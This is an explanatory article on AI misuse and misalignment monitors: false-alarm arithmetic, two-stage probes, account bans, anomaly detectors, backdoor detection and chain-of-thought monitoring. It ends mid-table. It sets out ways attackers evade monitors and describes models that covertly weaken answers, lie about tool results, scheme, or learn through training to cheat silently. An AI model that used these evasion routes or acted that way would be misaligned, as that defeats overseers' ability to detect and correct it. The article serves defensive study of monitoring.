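When harm is rare, the share of flags that are correct is close to πR/F, where π is the rate of harm, R is recall and F is the false positive rate. Halving the false positive rate nearly doubles this share, while raising recall from 90% to 99% increases it by only a tenth.

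Suppose the company lowers the threshold, doubling its flags to 100,000 a day and raising recall from 90% to 95%. By the same arithmetic, it catches five more harmful exchanges a day but raises about 50,000 more false alarms, or about 10,000 for each additional harmful exchange caught. That may be worthwhile if a flag triggers a cheap automatic check, but it would be indefensible if each flag led to a report to the police.

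False alarms also affect some users more than others. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, passes flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when the testing company Vals AI counted every such handover as a failure, the model's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Its accuracy on graduate-level science questions, however, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The safeguards had therefore intercepted at least 37% of those questions, all from a standard exam. A chemist could find the model nearly unusable even if the average user noticed no difference.

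Two monitors with the same average flag rate can differ in how often they flag a particular kind of harmless request. When Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and separate classifiers to flag 0.1% of the same public chats, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

### A second look instead of a refusal

Anthropic's two-stage system checks a suspicious exchange again before refusing it. A probe that uses little compute scores every exchange as the model writes its answer. If the score passes a fairly low threshold, a classifier that uses more compute also examines the exchange. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

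If the company refused every escalated exchange, it would refuse 110 times as many exchanges. The probe's false alarms use only some computing time, so its threshold can be low enough to catch many doubtful cases. In an earlier version of the system, the researchers reversed the usual procedure for the first stage by setting its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their own red-teaming and accepting that about 10% of traffic would go to the second stage.

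The first stage has to use little compute because it runs on everything. In that earlier version, it was a language model that needed about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier, and it accounted for 77% of the total. A probe needs almost no extra compute because it reuses activations that the protected model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for a mid-sized public model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate monitor. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to compute, down from 23.7% for the classifiers that Sharma and colleagues described in 2025.

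The final score is a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores in log-odds, with 55% of the weight on the probe. If the probe's estimate of the chance of harm is 88% and the classifier's is 5%, the final score is about 44%.

An exchange that stays below the probe's threshold passes without the classifier ever examining it. The overall recall is therefore

R = R₁ × R₂,

where R₁ is the share of harmful exchanges that the probe escalates and R₂ is the share of those that the system then refuses. With rates of 98% and 95%, the system catches 93.1% of harmful exchanges. A perfect second stage would raise that only to 98%. A broad first stage is a form of tolerance in flagging that adds few refusals, but an attacker who can reliably keep the probe's score low has nothing to fear from the classifier.

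Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds on one probe. The probe passes inputs that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one, and a language model decides the cases in between. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of inputs gave a lower weighted error than using either monitor alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. The language model doesn't have to check the most suspicious inputs, but this makes forced alarms easier, because an attacker who can push the probe's score above the upper threshold doesn't have to fool the language model.

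A second look can also come after the answer. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a system in which Claude assesses the conversation after each of its responses. It reports whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, and how urgently a person should review it. At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

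A 1% false-positive rate would produce a million false alarms for every 100 million harmless conversations. That would be far too many if each alarm triggered a refusal, but a priority score lets reviewers start with the most serious cases. The assessment comes too late to stop the answer, but it can still lead the company to investigate the account. The 78% figure measures agreement with another monitor, so it doesn't count harm that both overlooked. Still, the researchers report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

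### Repeated attempts and closed accounts

A recall of 99% sounds high until an attacker tries again. If the monitor catches each attempt with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting past the monitor, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If every failed attempt is flagged and the company closes the account at the third flag, the attacker must succeed within three attempts, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Closing the account lowers the risk by limiting the number of attempts, even though the monitor judges each request no more accurately.

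How well a three-flag rule for closing accounts works depends on how the company counts flags. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless messages at random. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless messages a year has about a 1.4% chance of reaching three flags, while someone who sends 10,000 has an 88% chance. Counting only flags from the same day toward the three solves most of this problem. A person who sends 20 harmless messages in a day has about a one in seven million chance of losing the account. However, false flags are not random in practice, and a chemist could easily get three in an afternoon.

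Mistaken bans happen. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says the company banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About one appeal in nine succeeded, but that isn't the share of all bans that were wrong, because few people appealed and those with a good case were probably more likely to. The total also includes bans that didn't depend on a monitor flagging content, such as those for creating an account from an unsupported location.

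The calculation for attackers assumes that attempts are independent and that closing an account stops its owner. The first assumption fails when attackers learn from failed attempts what doesn't work. Suppose the chance of getting through starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each failure. The chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is then about 90%, compared with 18% if each attempt had an independent 1% chance.

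The formula can also fail when attempts are too similar. Suppose 99 attackers in 100 have no disguise that works, and the other has one that always works. If everyone tries once, the monitor catches 99% of attempts. Closing accounts doesn't stop the successful attacker, who gets through on the first try and is never flagged. Account limits are most useful against people who have to use the monitored system itself to search for a weakness.

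The other assumption, that an attacker keeps the same account, fails if the attacker can open new ones. Even without learning from earlier attempts, an attacker who gets three attempts per account needs 23 accounts for a 50% chance of success. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) proposes defences that accumulate evidence over a user's many requests. These also rely on the user keeping a stable account or other identifier, so their effectiveness depends on how hard it is to replace an account.

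Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, suggest measuring that difficulty in units of time. Their hypothetical company suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. It also checks identities to make it harder for banned users to get new accounts. During the test, red-teamers who would have been banned keep their accounts, but the company adds a penalty to the time they have spent. A separate team estimates the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks.

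Suppose an attack takes 27 hours to develop and raises 300 flags along the way. If each account is banned after three flags, the attacker uses up 100 accounts. The bans add about eight hours if replacing an account takes five minutes, and about 200 hours if it takes two hours. Better identity checks that cause this longer delay protect the system more than a modest improvement in recall could.

### Damage without an alarm

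Engineers who protect water plants and power grids have faced attackers who adapt to any threshold. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) studied anomaly detectors that predict each sensor reading from the physics of the plant and raise an alarm if the reading differs too much from the prediction. In a test water plant, one of their detectors caught every attack they first tried, so its recall on those attacks was 100%.

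The researchers then assumed an attacker who knew the physical model, the test and the threshold, and who always kept the detector's score just below the threshold. Recall against this attacker is zero by definition, whatever the setting. A lower threshold can still help, because it forces the false readings closer to normal and so limits the damage. The researchers therefore replaced recall with two quantities:

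- **Damage:** the furthest an undetected attack can push the plant from its proper state per unit of time.
- **Usability:** the average time between false alarms when nobody is attacking.

One detector is better than another if it allows less damage for the same time between false alarms. The time between false alarms is also easier to interpret than a percentage, since operators can tell whether they could tolerate a false alarm every hour.

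This measure revealed a large difference between two kinds of test. A test without memory raises an alarm whenever one reading differs from its prediction by more than a threshold τ. A cumulative test keeps a running total S, updated at each reading by

new S = max(0, S + |r| − δ),

where r is the difference between the reading and the prediction, and δ is an allowance for ordinary noise. It raises an alarm when S exceeds its own threshold. Against the test without memory, an attacker can falsify every reading by τ indefinitely. Against the cumulative test, the attacker can make one larger change but must then keep the error to δ per reading, or the total will cross the threshold.

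In the water plant, attackers tried to make a tank overflow by reporting a level lower than the real one. The cumulative test could prevent a spill at a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes. The test without memory could prevent a spill only at very small thresholds, which caused many false alarms. The 170-minute figure is rough because it comes from about three alarms in eight hours of normal operation.

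Better predictions also slowed attackers down. In another part of the plant, acidic water (pH below 5) would damage the equipment. No model could stop an undetected attacker from eventually reaching that level, but it took more than five minutes against the best physical model and less than three against the others.

A company could use a cumulative test on its users. Suppose a member of the detective forum gives away the ending through hints that each score 0.6, below the filter's threshold of 0.8. The moderators could add up each member's scores, after subtracting an allowance of 0.2 per post, and review anyone whose total exceeds 1.5. Each hint would add 0.4, so the fourth would trigger a review, while a member whose posts score 0.1 would stay at zero. Someone who kept every score at 0.2 would avoid review, but would have to give away much less in each post.

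The comparison works best for harm that builds up gradually. A tank takes time to overflow, but a single answer from a language model may contain everything an attacker wants. For misuse monitors, a closer equivalent of damage would be the number of useful harmful answers that a skilled attacker can get in a week without losing access. The red-teaming results from Anthropic's monitors provide something similar, since they include the number of successful attacks and how long those attacks took.

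False alarms can also help attackers hide. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes attacks that raise no alarms from "hidden" attacks, which raise alarms at exactly the detector's usual false alarm rate. Operators might notice if a detector suddenly stopped raising alarms, but a hidden attack leaves the alarm rate unchanged. Similarly, if a misuse monitor's flags only add conversations to a review queue, and reviewers expect nearly every flag to be false and read only a few, an attacker may trigger some flags without being caught.

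### How much to tell the user

An open refusal helps innocent users, who can rephrase the request, appeal or go elsewhere, but attackers also learn from it which attempts failed. Showing the monitor's score would help attackers more, because they could see whether each small change brought them closer to the threshold.

Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Claude Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker answers to requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry from researchers and developers, it apologised and made the restriction visible.

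In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic said that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust and take longer to build. It said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly, with very few false positives. This is an advantage because developers have less need to flag a wide margin around known harm if attackers can't tell where the boundary is. After the reversal, the company told Goldman that users might see more false positives as it refined its classifiers.

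But secrecy makes each remaining false positive worse, because a user who doesn't know that an answer was deliberately weakened may rely on it and has no reason to appeal. The company also loses the complaints that would reveal its mistakes. Secrecy may not last either, since an attacker who can judge the quality of an answer can notice when it drops.

Other arrangements give attackers less information without misleading anyone. A company can announce a refusal but withhold the score, or answer a doubtful request normally and review the account later, as self-assessment allows. Delayed review makes it hard for attackers to tell which request raised suspicion, but it lets the answer through, so it suits requests where one answer does little harm. For requests about mass-casualty weapons, an immediate refusal is probably better, even though it gives attackers more information.

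### When the traffic changes

A threshold keeps its false positive rate only while harmless traffic resembles the data used to set it. Cunningham and colleagues set their separate classifiers and their exchange classifier to refuse the same share of public chats, but on Anthropic's real traffic the separate classifiers refused almost twice as many exchanges as the exchange classifier did.

Errors can be much larger when people start sending a new kind of input. One of the Gemini probes flagged 44% of very long harmless inputs at a threshold chosen on short ones. If such inputs grew from almost none to 1% of traffic, they would add 0.44 percentage points to the false positive rate, so a monitor that had flagged 0.05% of harmless traffic would flag nearly ten times as much.

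Developers can detect such changes with a shadow deployment, in which a monitor scores real traffic but does not act on its verdicts. Cunningham and colleagues measured their final system's refusal rate this way. Developers can then compare flag rates by language, length and subject, and adjust the threshold or retrain the monitor where the rate has changed. Separate thresholds for different kinds of traffic make false alarm rates more even, but attackers will look for the kind with the most lenient threshold and make their requests resemble it.

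Automatically adjusting the threshold to produce a fixed number of flags would be dangerous. Suppose a company fixes the number at 50,000 a day, and someone sends 20,000 junk requests designed to set off the monitor. The threshold rises until 20,000 other flags disappear, some of which may have been correct. A campaign of real attacks would have the same effect, making the monitor more lenient just as harm became more common. The company should instead hold the false positive rate steady by having people check a random sample of flagged exchanges to estimate how many flags are false.

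Sampling works less well for missed detections. If one exchange in a million is harmful and the monitor already catches most of them, reviewers would have to read several million passed exchanges to find one miss. Developers can search more efficiently by running a stronger classifier on part of the passed traffic, but that finds only the harm that classifier recognises. In the scheme Clymer and colleagues propose, red-teamers therefore keep attacking the system after release, and the company pays outsiders to report attacks that work. The company adds those attacks to the training data and updates its classifiers every 24 hours. Each update changes the scores, so the company has to recheck the threshold against fresh harmless traffic.

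## Anomaly detectors and the definition of normal

A misuse monitor trained on more reworded attacks flags more inputs. An anomaly detector learns only from normal examples, so it flags fewer inputs when its developers add more kinds of harmless examples. For an anomaly detector, tolerance therefore means letting more inputs through, as when a forum's moderators let odd spelling through their junk filter.

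### How surprising the words are

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Before reading each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the n tokens that actually appear had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n).

A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the formula averages this over the text. A perplexity of 10 means the model predicted the text as poorly, on average, as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

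If a model gives the four words of "The butler did it" the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the perplexity is about 2.8. If the last word is instead "trigonometry", with a probability of 1/1,000, the perplexity is about 11.2.

Averaging can hide a short anomaly in a long text. A conversation of 1,000 tokens with an average surprise of 2 has a perplexity of 7.4. If ten of the tokens have a surprise of 8 instead, the average rises only to 2.06 and the perplexity to 7.8. In a message of 20 tokens, the same ten would raise the perplexity to 148. Feng and colleagues found that perplexity worked well on extreme flattery, which fills an answer with surprising words, but badly on conversations in which an assistant lied about using a tool, because only a few tokens were unusual.

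One remedy, as with the Gemini probes, is to judge the text by its most suspicious short stretch. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, tested this on 1,012 attacks, each a harmful request with text added by a program, and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to match the perplexity of the more fluent attacks. Because of this matching, perplexity over the whole prompt could do no better than chance, and its AUC was between 0.46 and 0.51 on six language models. Scoring short windows instead gave an AUC between 0.77 and 0.91, using the best window length for each model. Windows of 20 tokens did worse than shorter ones because they averaged the attack with the harmless text beside it.

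Alshaalan and Rodrigues also built a detector that, like the cumulative test in the water plant, adds up how far the model's uncertainty about each next token exceeds its usual level. Its AUC matched or beat the best window's on five of the six models. The researchers warn that attackers may adapt to it.

Perplexity filters can also flag harmless text. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so a filter may raise many false alarms on them. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), a perplexity filter caught all the attacks that a program had generated without regard to fluency, but it also flagged about one in ten harmless prompts. It passed every plainly worded harmful request because the researchers had set its threshold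 at the highest perplexity among those requests.

### How far the activations lie from normal

The Mahalanobis distance uses a model's activations instead of its predictions. The activations f(x) for all the normal examples form a cloud of points with a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ. The matrix describes the shape of the cloud, meaning how widely each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together. The distance of a new input x from the cloud is

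d(x) = √((f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)).

The Σ⁻¹ makes a step count for less in directions where normal examples vary a lot, and for more where they hardly vary.

Suppose the forum's moderators describe each post by its number of words and its number of sentences, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. One post is two standard deviations above average on both. Another is two above average in words but two below in sentences. Both posts are 2.8 standard deviations from the average post in a straight line, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because long posts usually have many sentences.

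Allowing for the shape of the cloud can separate safe from toxic text much better. In *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), the Mahalanobis distance separated 10,000 safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones with an AUC of 0.944, against 0.733 for straight-line distance. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses a variant that measures an input's distance to a cloud of known safe inputs and to a cloud of known unsafe ones, and treats the input as unfamiliar only if it is far from both.

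### Failures that the training data left out

Researchers can't easily test an existing monitor on unforeseen failures, because companies have already trained most monitors on huge collections of known failures. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own classifier on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, leaving out seven kinds of failure to use for testing. They call the benchmark MOOD, short for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

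The researchers had a language model search a sample of the training data to check that the omitted failures were absent. The model flagged matches in under 3% of conversations for six of the failures and in 7.8% for the seventh, "controlling" behaviour. The researchers attributed most of these matches to mistakes by the model.

They then added a multiple of each anomaly score to the classifier's score, using the largest multiple that did not reduce recall on familiar harm. The table gives recall when each monitor flags 1% of familiar harmless conversations. All the monitors in the table use the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a language model from Google.

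| Kind of failure | Classifier alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about a failed or missing tool | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Using tools secretly | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
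| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| **Published average** | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| **Average without familiar harm** | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published averages, which rise from 38.8% to 45.7%, include familiar kinds of harm. On the seven unseen failures alone, adding both anomaly scores raises the classifier's average recall from 31.3% to 39.2%.

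Most of the gain comes from jailbreaks, scheming and flattery. Every monitor in the table caught less than a tenth of the insecure code and less than a tenth of each kind of deception about tools. In one test conversation, a tool for creating playlists returns an error and the assistant says the playlist is ready. Neither message is strange by itself, and the assistant's answer is dishonest only because of the error before it.

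Feng and colleagues also trained five classifiers and used the highest of the five scores, hoping that at least one classifier would react to an unfamiliar failure. Average recall was 37.1%, slightly below a single classifier's, because the five gave nearly the same scores and missed the same conversations.

The benefit of the anomaly scores also depends on how many false alarms the developers will accept. The next table gives the published averages at three false positive rates. Three of the figures at the 1% rate differ slightly from the main results.

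| False positive rate | Classifier alone | Five classifiers | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33.7% | 34.0% | 36.0% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 1% | 38.8% | 37.0% | 43.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% |
| 2% | 44.1% | 42.5% | 48.2% | 56.3% | 50.2% |

At a false-positive rate of 2%, the Mahalanobis distance adds 12 percentage points to the classifier's recall, but at 0.5% it adds just over one. Anthropic's final misuse monitor flagged 0.05% of real traffic. The benchmark can't measure performance at such a low rate, because 0.05% of its 2,160 harmless conversations is about one conversation.

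The gains also varied with the underlying model. With both anomaly scores added, a classifier built on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model slightly outperformed one built on a Qwen model about 20 times larger without the scores (36.7% against 36.0%). On the largest Gemma model, both scores together added only 0.4 percentage points.

Learning about more kinds of harm often helped more than learning what was normal. When the researchers trained the classifier on six of the unseen failures and tested it on the seventh, recall on scheming rose from 37.1% to 81.6%, and recall on secret tool use from 2.8% to 40.7%. Recall on insecure code was still only 1.9%. Some of the gain comes from similarities between the test sets, such as the two that involve deception about tools. A failure that nobody foresaw may not resemble anything in the training data.

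### Twenty Swahili conversations

MOOD also includes a test on unfamiliar but harmless inputs, using 500 conversations machine-translated into Swahili. It keeps the thresholds set on familiar conversations.

| Monitor | Harmless Swahili flagged | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.0% | 38.8% |
| With perplexity | 10.9% | 43.1% |
| With Mahalanobis | 98.4% | 44.8% |
| With both | 97.8% | 45.7% |
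| With Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% | 44.8% |

A monitor that flags 98.4% of harmless Swahili text is useless to people who write in Swahili, but adding 20 examples eliminated most of these false positives.

It may seem odd that 20 examples can have such an effect among tens of thousands, but it follows from the formula. English conversations presumably vary very little in the direction that separates English from Swahili, so the Mahalanobis distance treats a step that way as enormous. A few Swahili examples give the cloud some width in that direction. If the new examples all lie at one spot, originally at distance d, and make up a small share p of the enlarged stock, their new distance is about

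d / √(1 + p d²).

With 20 examples in a stock of 40,000, an original distance of 200 falls to about 44. However far away the spot started, it can't end up further than about 45. Feng and colleagues say that distances typically range from 50 to 100, so Swahili would no longer stand out in this example.

The wider cloud covers more than Swahili. The detector treats the cloud as an ellipsoid, so stretching it towards Swahili stretches it equally in the opposite direction, where the developers may have added no examples. Nobody has checked whether real text produces activations there. If some does, the detector will accept it, much as the face recognition systems accepted random vectors from empty regions.

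The benchmark contains no harmful Swahili, so the unchanged recall of 44.8% doesn't measure how much of it the monitor catches. Before the change, the anomaly score would probably have caught most of it, along with nearly everything else in Swahili. After the change, detection depends mostly on the classifier. The classifier flagged no harmless Swahili, but neither would one that could not read the language and gave everything in it a low score. The 20 examples help attackers very little if the classifier catches 90% of harmful Swahili, but a great deal if it catches 10%.

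Results from other monitors suggest this risk is real. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), people and two guard models judged whether models' answers to 50 harmful prompts in each language were safe. The guards agreed with the people on 100% and 88% of the Korean answers, but on only 70% and 64% of the Swahili answers. The samples are small, and the figures do not separate missed harm from false alarms.

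Attackers may also get worse answers in such languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that models' answers were more often unsafe in African languages than in English, but also more often badly written. It warns that a garbled answer can look like a refusal, which makes a model seem safer than it is.

Researchers could measure how much the 20 examples reduce recall on average by translating harmful conversations into Swahili and comparing recall before and after adding the examples. Measuring what attackers could exploit would require red-teamers to search the newly accepted region for harmful requests that pass the monitor and still get useful answers. Until someone has done this, developers should check that the classifier can recognise harm in a language before they add examples in that language to the stock.

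### Unusual inputs and harmful ones

Ganguly and colleagues argue that it is better to learn what safe use looks like than to keep listing harms. They trained their detector on about 40,000 safe English prompts and no harmful ones. One version had an AUC of about 0.98 on toxic text in each of 14 languages, which seems to contradict the Swahili result.

The tests measured different things, though. For each language, Ganguly and colleagues compared harmful text in that language with their own harmless prompts, which were in English. A detector that flagged all non-English text would do well on this comparison but fail the Swahili test, where the non-English text is harmless.

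The detector did much worse when harmful and harmless prompts looked alike. On XSTest, a collection built around such pairs, its two versions had AUCs of 0.58 and 0.68. On a benchmark of harmless prompts that look dangerous, one version flagged 22% of the prompts and the other 25% when set to catch 95% of harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3, which was trained on examples of harm, flagged 15%.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) gives separate results for strange wording and harmful content. Across four language models, a detector calibrated only on harmless examples flagged 92% to 100% of the harmful requests that used one kind of role-playing disguise. When harmful requests had no disguise, it flagged 27% on Llama 3, 61% on Gemma 2, and 65% and 92% on two sizes of Qwen.

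A disguise that helps a request get past a classifier can therefore make it easier for an anomaly detector to catch, which is a good reason to use both. The anomaly detector loses this advantage when the disguise is ordinary, such as a widely spoken language that the developers have added to the normal examples.

### An ordinary answer for an unusual reason

A model can produce a normal-looking answer in an abnormal way. An image classifier might label a photograph "plane" because it shows wings, or because someone trained the classifier with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes it give that label whenever a small checkerboard appears in the corner. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to distinguish these cases by checking whether the model reached its answer through its usual internal process.

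*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested the idea on models trained to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one set, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The detectors learned from easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among harder questions with new names. Detectors had generally done better on an earlier version of the test that used only the names Alice and Bob, probably because they could recognise the name instead of the reasoning.

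The table shows AUC averaged over the different detectors, for two language models.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86 to 0.96 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

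The best detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic, but none worked on every task and model. Llama had failed to learn the faulty rule properly for hemispheres, sentences and science, so there was little to detect. It had learned the rule for populations and sentiment, but the average detector still did no better than chance on them. Switching to another activation-based detector rarely helped, because a task that was hard for one was usually hard for the others.

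The science questions also show how a poor set of normal examples can mislead a detector. The answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. A model that reasoned normally about a hard question could look abnormal just because it gave the right answer.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, developed a method that does not look at activations. It works as follows:

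1. Collect trusted examples on which the model is known to work normally.
2. Make hundreds of slight random changes to the model's weights. After each change, record how well the model still predicts its original output for every trusted example and for the new input.
3. Calculate the correlation between the new input's record and each trusted example's record, and average the results. Flag the input if the average is low.

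If two photographs of planes both depend on the model's ability to recognise wings, changes that damage this ability will affect both. Different changes will affect a photograph that depends on the checkerboard, so its record will correlate only weakly with theirs.

The researchers tested the method on a two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 that they had trained to give a fixed hostile reply in certain circumstances. The table compares AUCs for three backdoors. For the last one, they had also trained the model to produce activations that a Mahalanobis detector would score as normal.

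| What sets off the backdoor | Mahalanobis | Best other activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography of a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A fixed tag, with disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The new method was clearly the best on the two harder backdoors. However, the researchers did not train a model to hide from it, although they had done so for the Mahalanobis detector, so the table does not show how it would do against an attacker who prepared for it. Each test also used only 313 normal inputs, too few to measure a very low false positive rate. The method separated Alice from Bob perfectly on a quirky arithmetic model, but the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones.

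The method is also slow. On a high-end chip, it took about 12 seconds per input for the Gemma model and 26 seconds for a Llama model with eight billion parameters, while the activation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, checking 100 million exchanges a day would require about 30,000 such chips running continuously. Keenan and colleagues suggest using the method to check inputs that a faster detector has already flagged.

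Neither this method nor any other test of a model's internal process can replace a misuse monitor. A model that explains how to make a poison may use the same chemistry knowledge it uses to help a student, in which case its processing is normal.

The method also depends on a clean set of trusted examples. In a test on images, Keenan and colleagues contaminated 5% of the trusted set with the backdoor trigger they were trying to detect. AUC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when the method averaged over all the trusted images. A more tolerant version, which passes an image if it behaves like any single class of trusted images, had a higher AUC with a clean set (0.997) but a lower one with a contaminated set (0.878).

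## Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Functional attribution disturbs a model's weights hundreds of times to investigate how the model reached an answer. Reading the reasoning that the model writes before it answers is much quicker, but this works only if the reasoning includes the information the monitor needs.

A chain-of-thought monitor looks for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It receives the model's reasoning, usually the task, and sometimes the answer and the agent's actions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) gives an obvious example, in which a model writes that it will lie to a user to get full access to their computer.

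### Messy notes and rejected options

A model's reasoning is more like working notes than prose for a reader. It can contain abbreviations, errors and several languages. Emmons and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, occasionally switched to Chinese regardless of the user's language. A monitor that flagged everything irregular would mostly flag harmless reasoning.

Tidy reasoning isn't necessarily safer than messy reasoning. In an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, the researcher Bronson Schoen argues that messy, jargon-laden reasoning can be a comparatively good sign. He says that as a model's real incentives move away from its stated values, it does more motivated reasoning (building a case for what it is going to do anyway) and gets better at fooling monitors.

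A monitor also has to tolerate honest reasoning that mentions a bad option. Suppose a coding agent has to repair a program that fails a test. It might write, "I could hard-code the expected answer, but that would be cheating, so I'll fix the sort function." Or it might write, "Fixing the sort function would take too long, so I'll hard-code the expected answer." The two notes share most of their words, but only the second should raise an alarm. A monitor that reacts to the word "cheating" would flag the first note and miss the second.

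Shorthand and rejected options call for opposite kinds of tolerance. The monitor has to flag a bad plan even when it is abbreviated, so it must recognise "hc exp. val" as a plan to hard-code the expected value. It also has to pass reasoning that considers a bad option, but only where the model really does reject it. If developers teach the monitor to pass any reasoning that calls an option wrong, a model can call the option wrong and then choose it.

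### A poor reader or a missing sentence

A monitor can miss misbehaviour because it misreads the evidence or because the reasoning contains none. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) separates these causes using a quantity called conditional mutual information, written

I(Z; O | X),

where X is the prompt, Z the reasoning and O the output. It measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. If it is zero, even a perfect reader learns nothing about the output from the reasoning. If it is high, a real monitor may still fail to use the information.

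A simple calculation shows how much omissions can matter. Suppose a share v of harmful runs contain visible evidence, and the monitor flags a share r of those. The other harmful runs look exactly like harmless ones, which the monitor flags at its false positive rate F. Then

recall = v × r + (1 − v) × F.

If 60% of harmful runs contain evidence, and a monitor flags 90% of those and 1% of all other runs, harmful or harmless, its recall is 54.4%. Flagging every run that contains evidence would raise recall only to 60.4%. To reach 80% by lowering its threshold, a monitor that already did this would have to flag half of all harmless runs.

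Changing a monitor's tolerance can replace one kind of error with another without improving its judgment. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three language models judge other models' analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, yet it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. An independent expert with the same materials agreed much better with the human labels, so the jury could have done better with the evidence it had. Under stricter instructions, which required it to quote code in support of each claim, the jury labelled almost no analysis as correct.

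### Training that finds what passes

A misuse monitor has to withstand people who search for its errors. Training can subject a chain-of-thought monitor to the same kind of search without a human attacker. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and training makes whatever earned a high reward more likely. If the reward includes a penalty for reasoning that a monitor flags, training favours reasoning that the monitor doesn't flag.

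Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at programming tasks. It works honestly in 900, and 300 of those pass the tests. It cheats in the other 100, which all pass, and its reasoning mentions the cheating in 90 of them. A monitor flags 90% of the cheats that the reasoning mentions and none of the silent ones, and flagged attempts get no reward. The rewarded attempts are then 300 honest ones, 9 open cheats and 10 silent cheats.

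| | Honest | Open cheating | Silent cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
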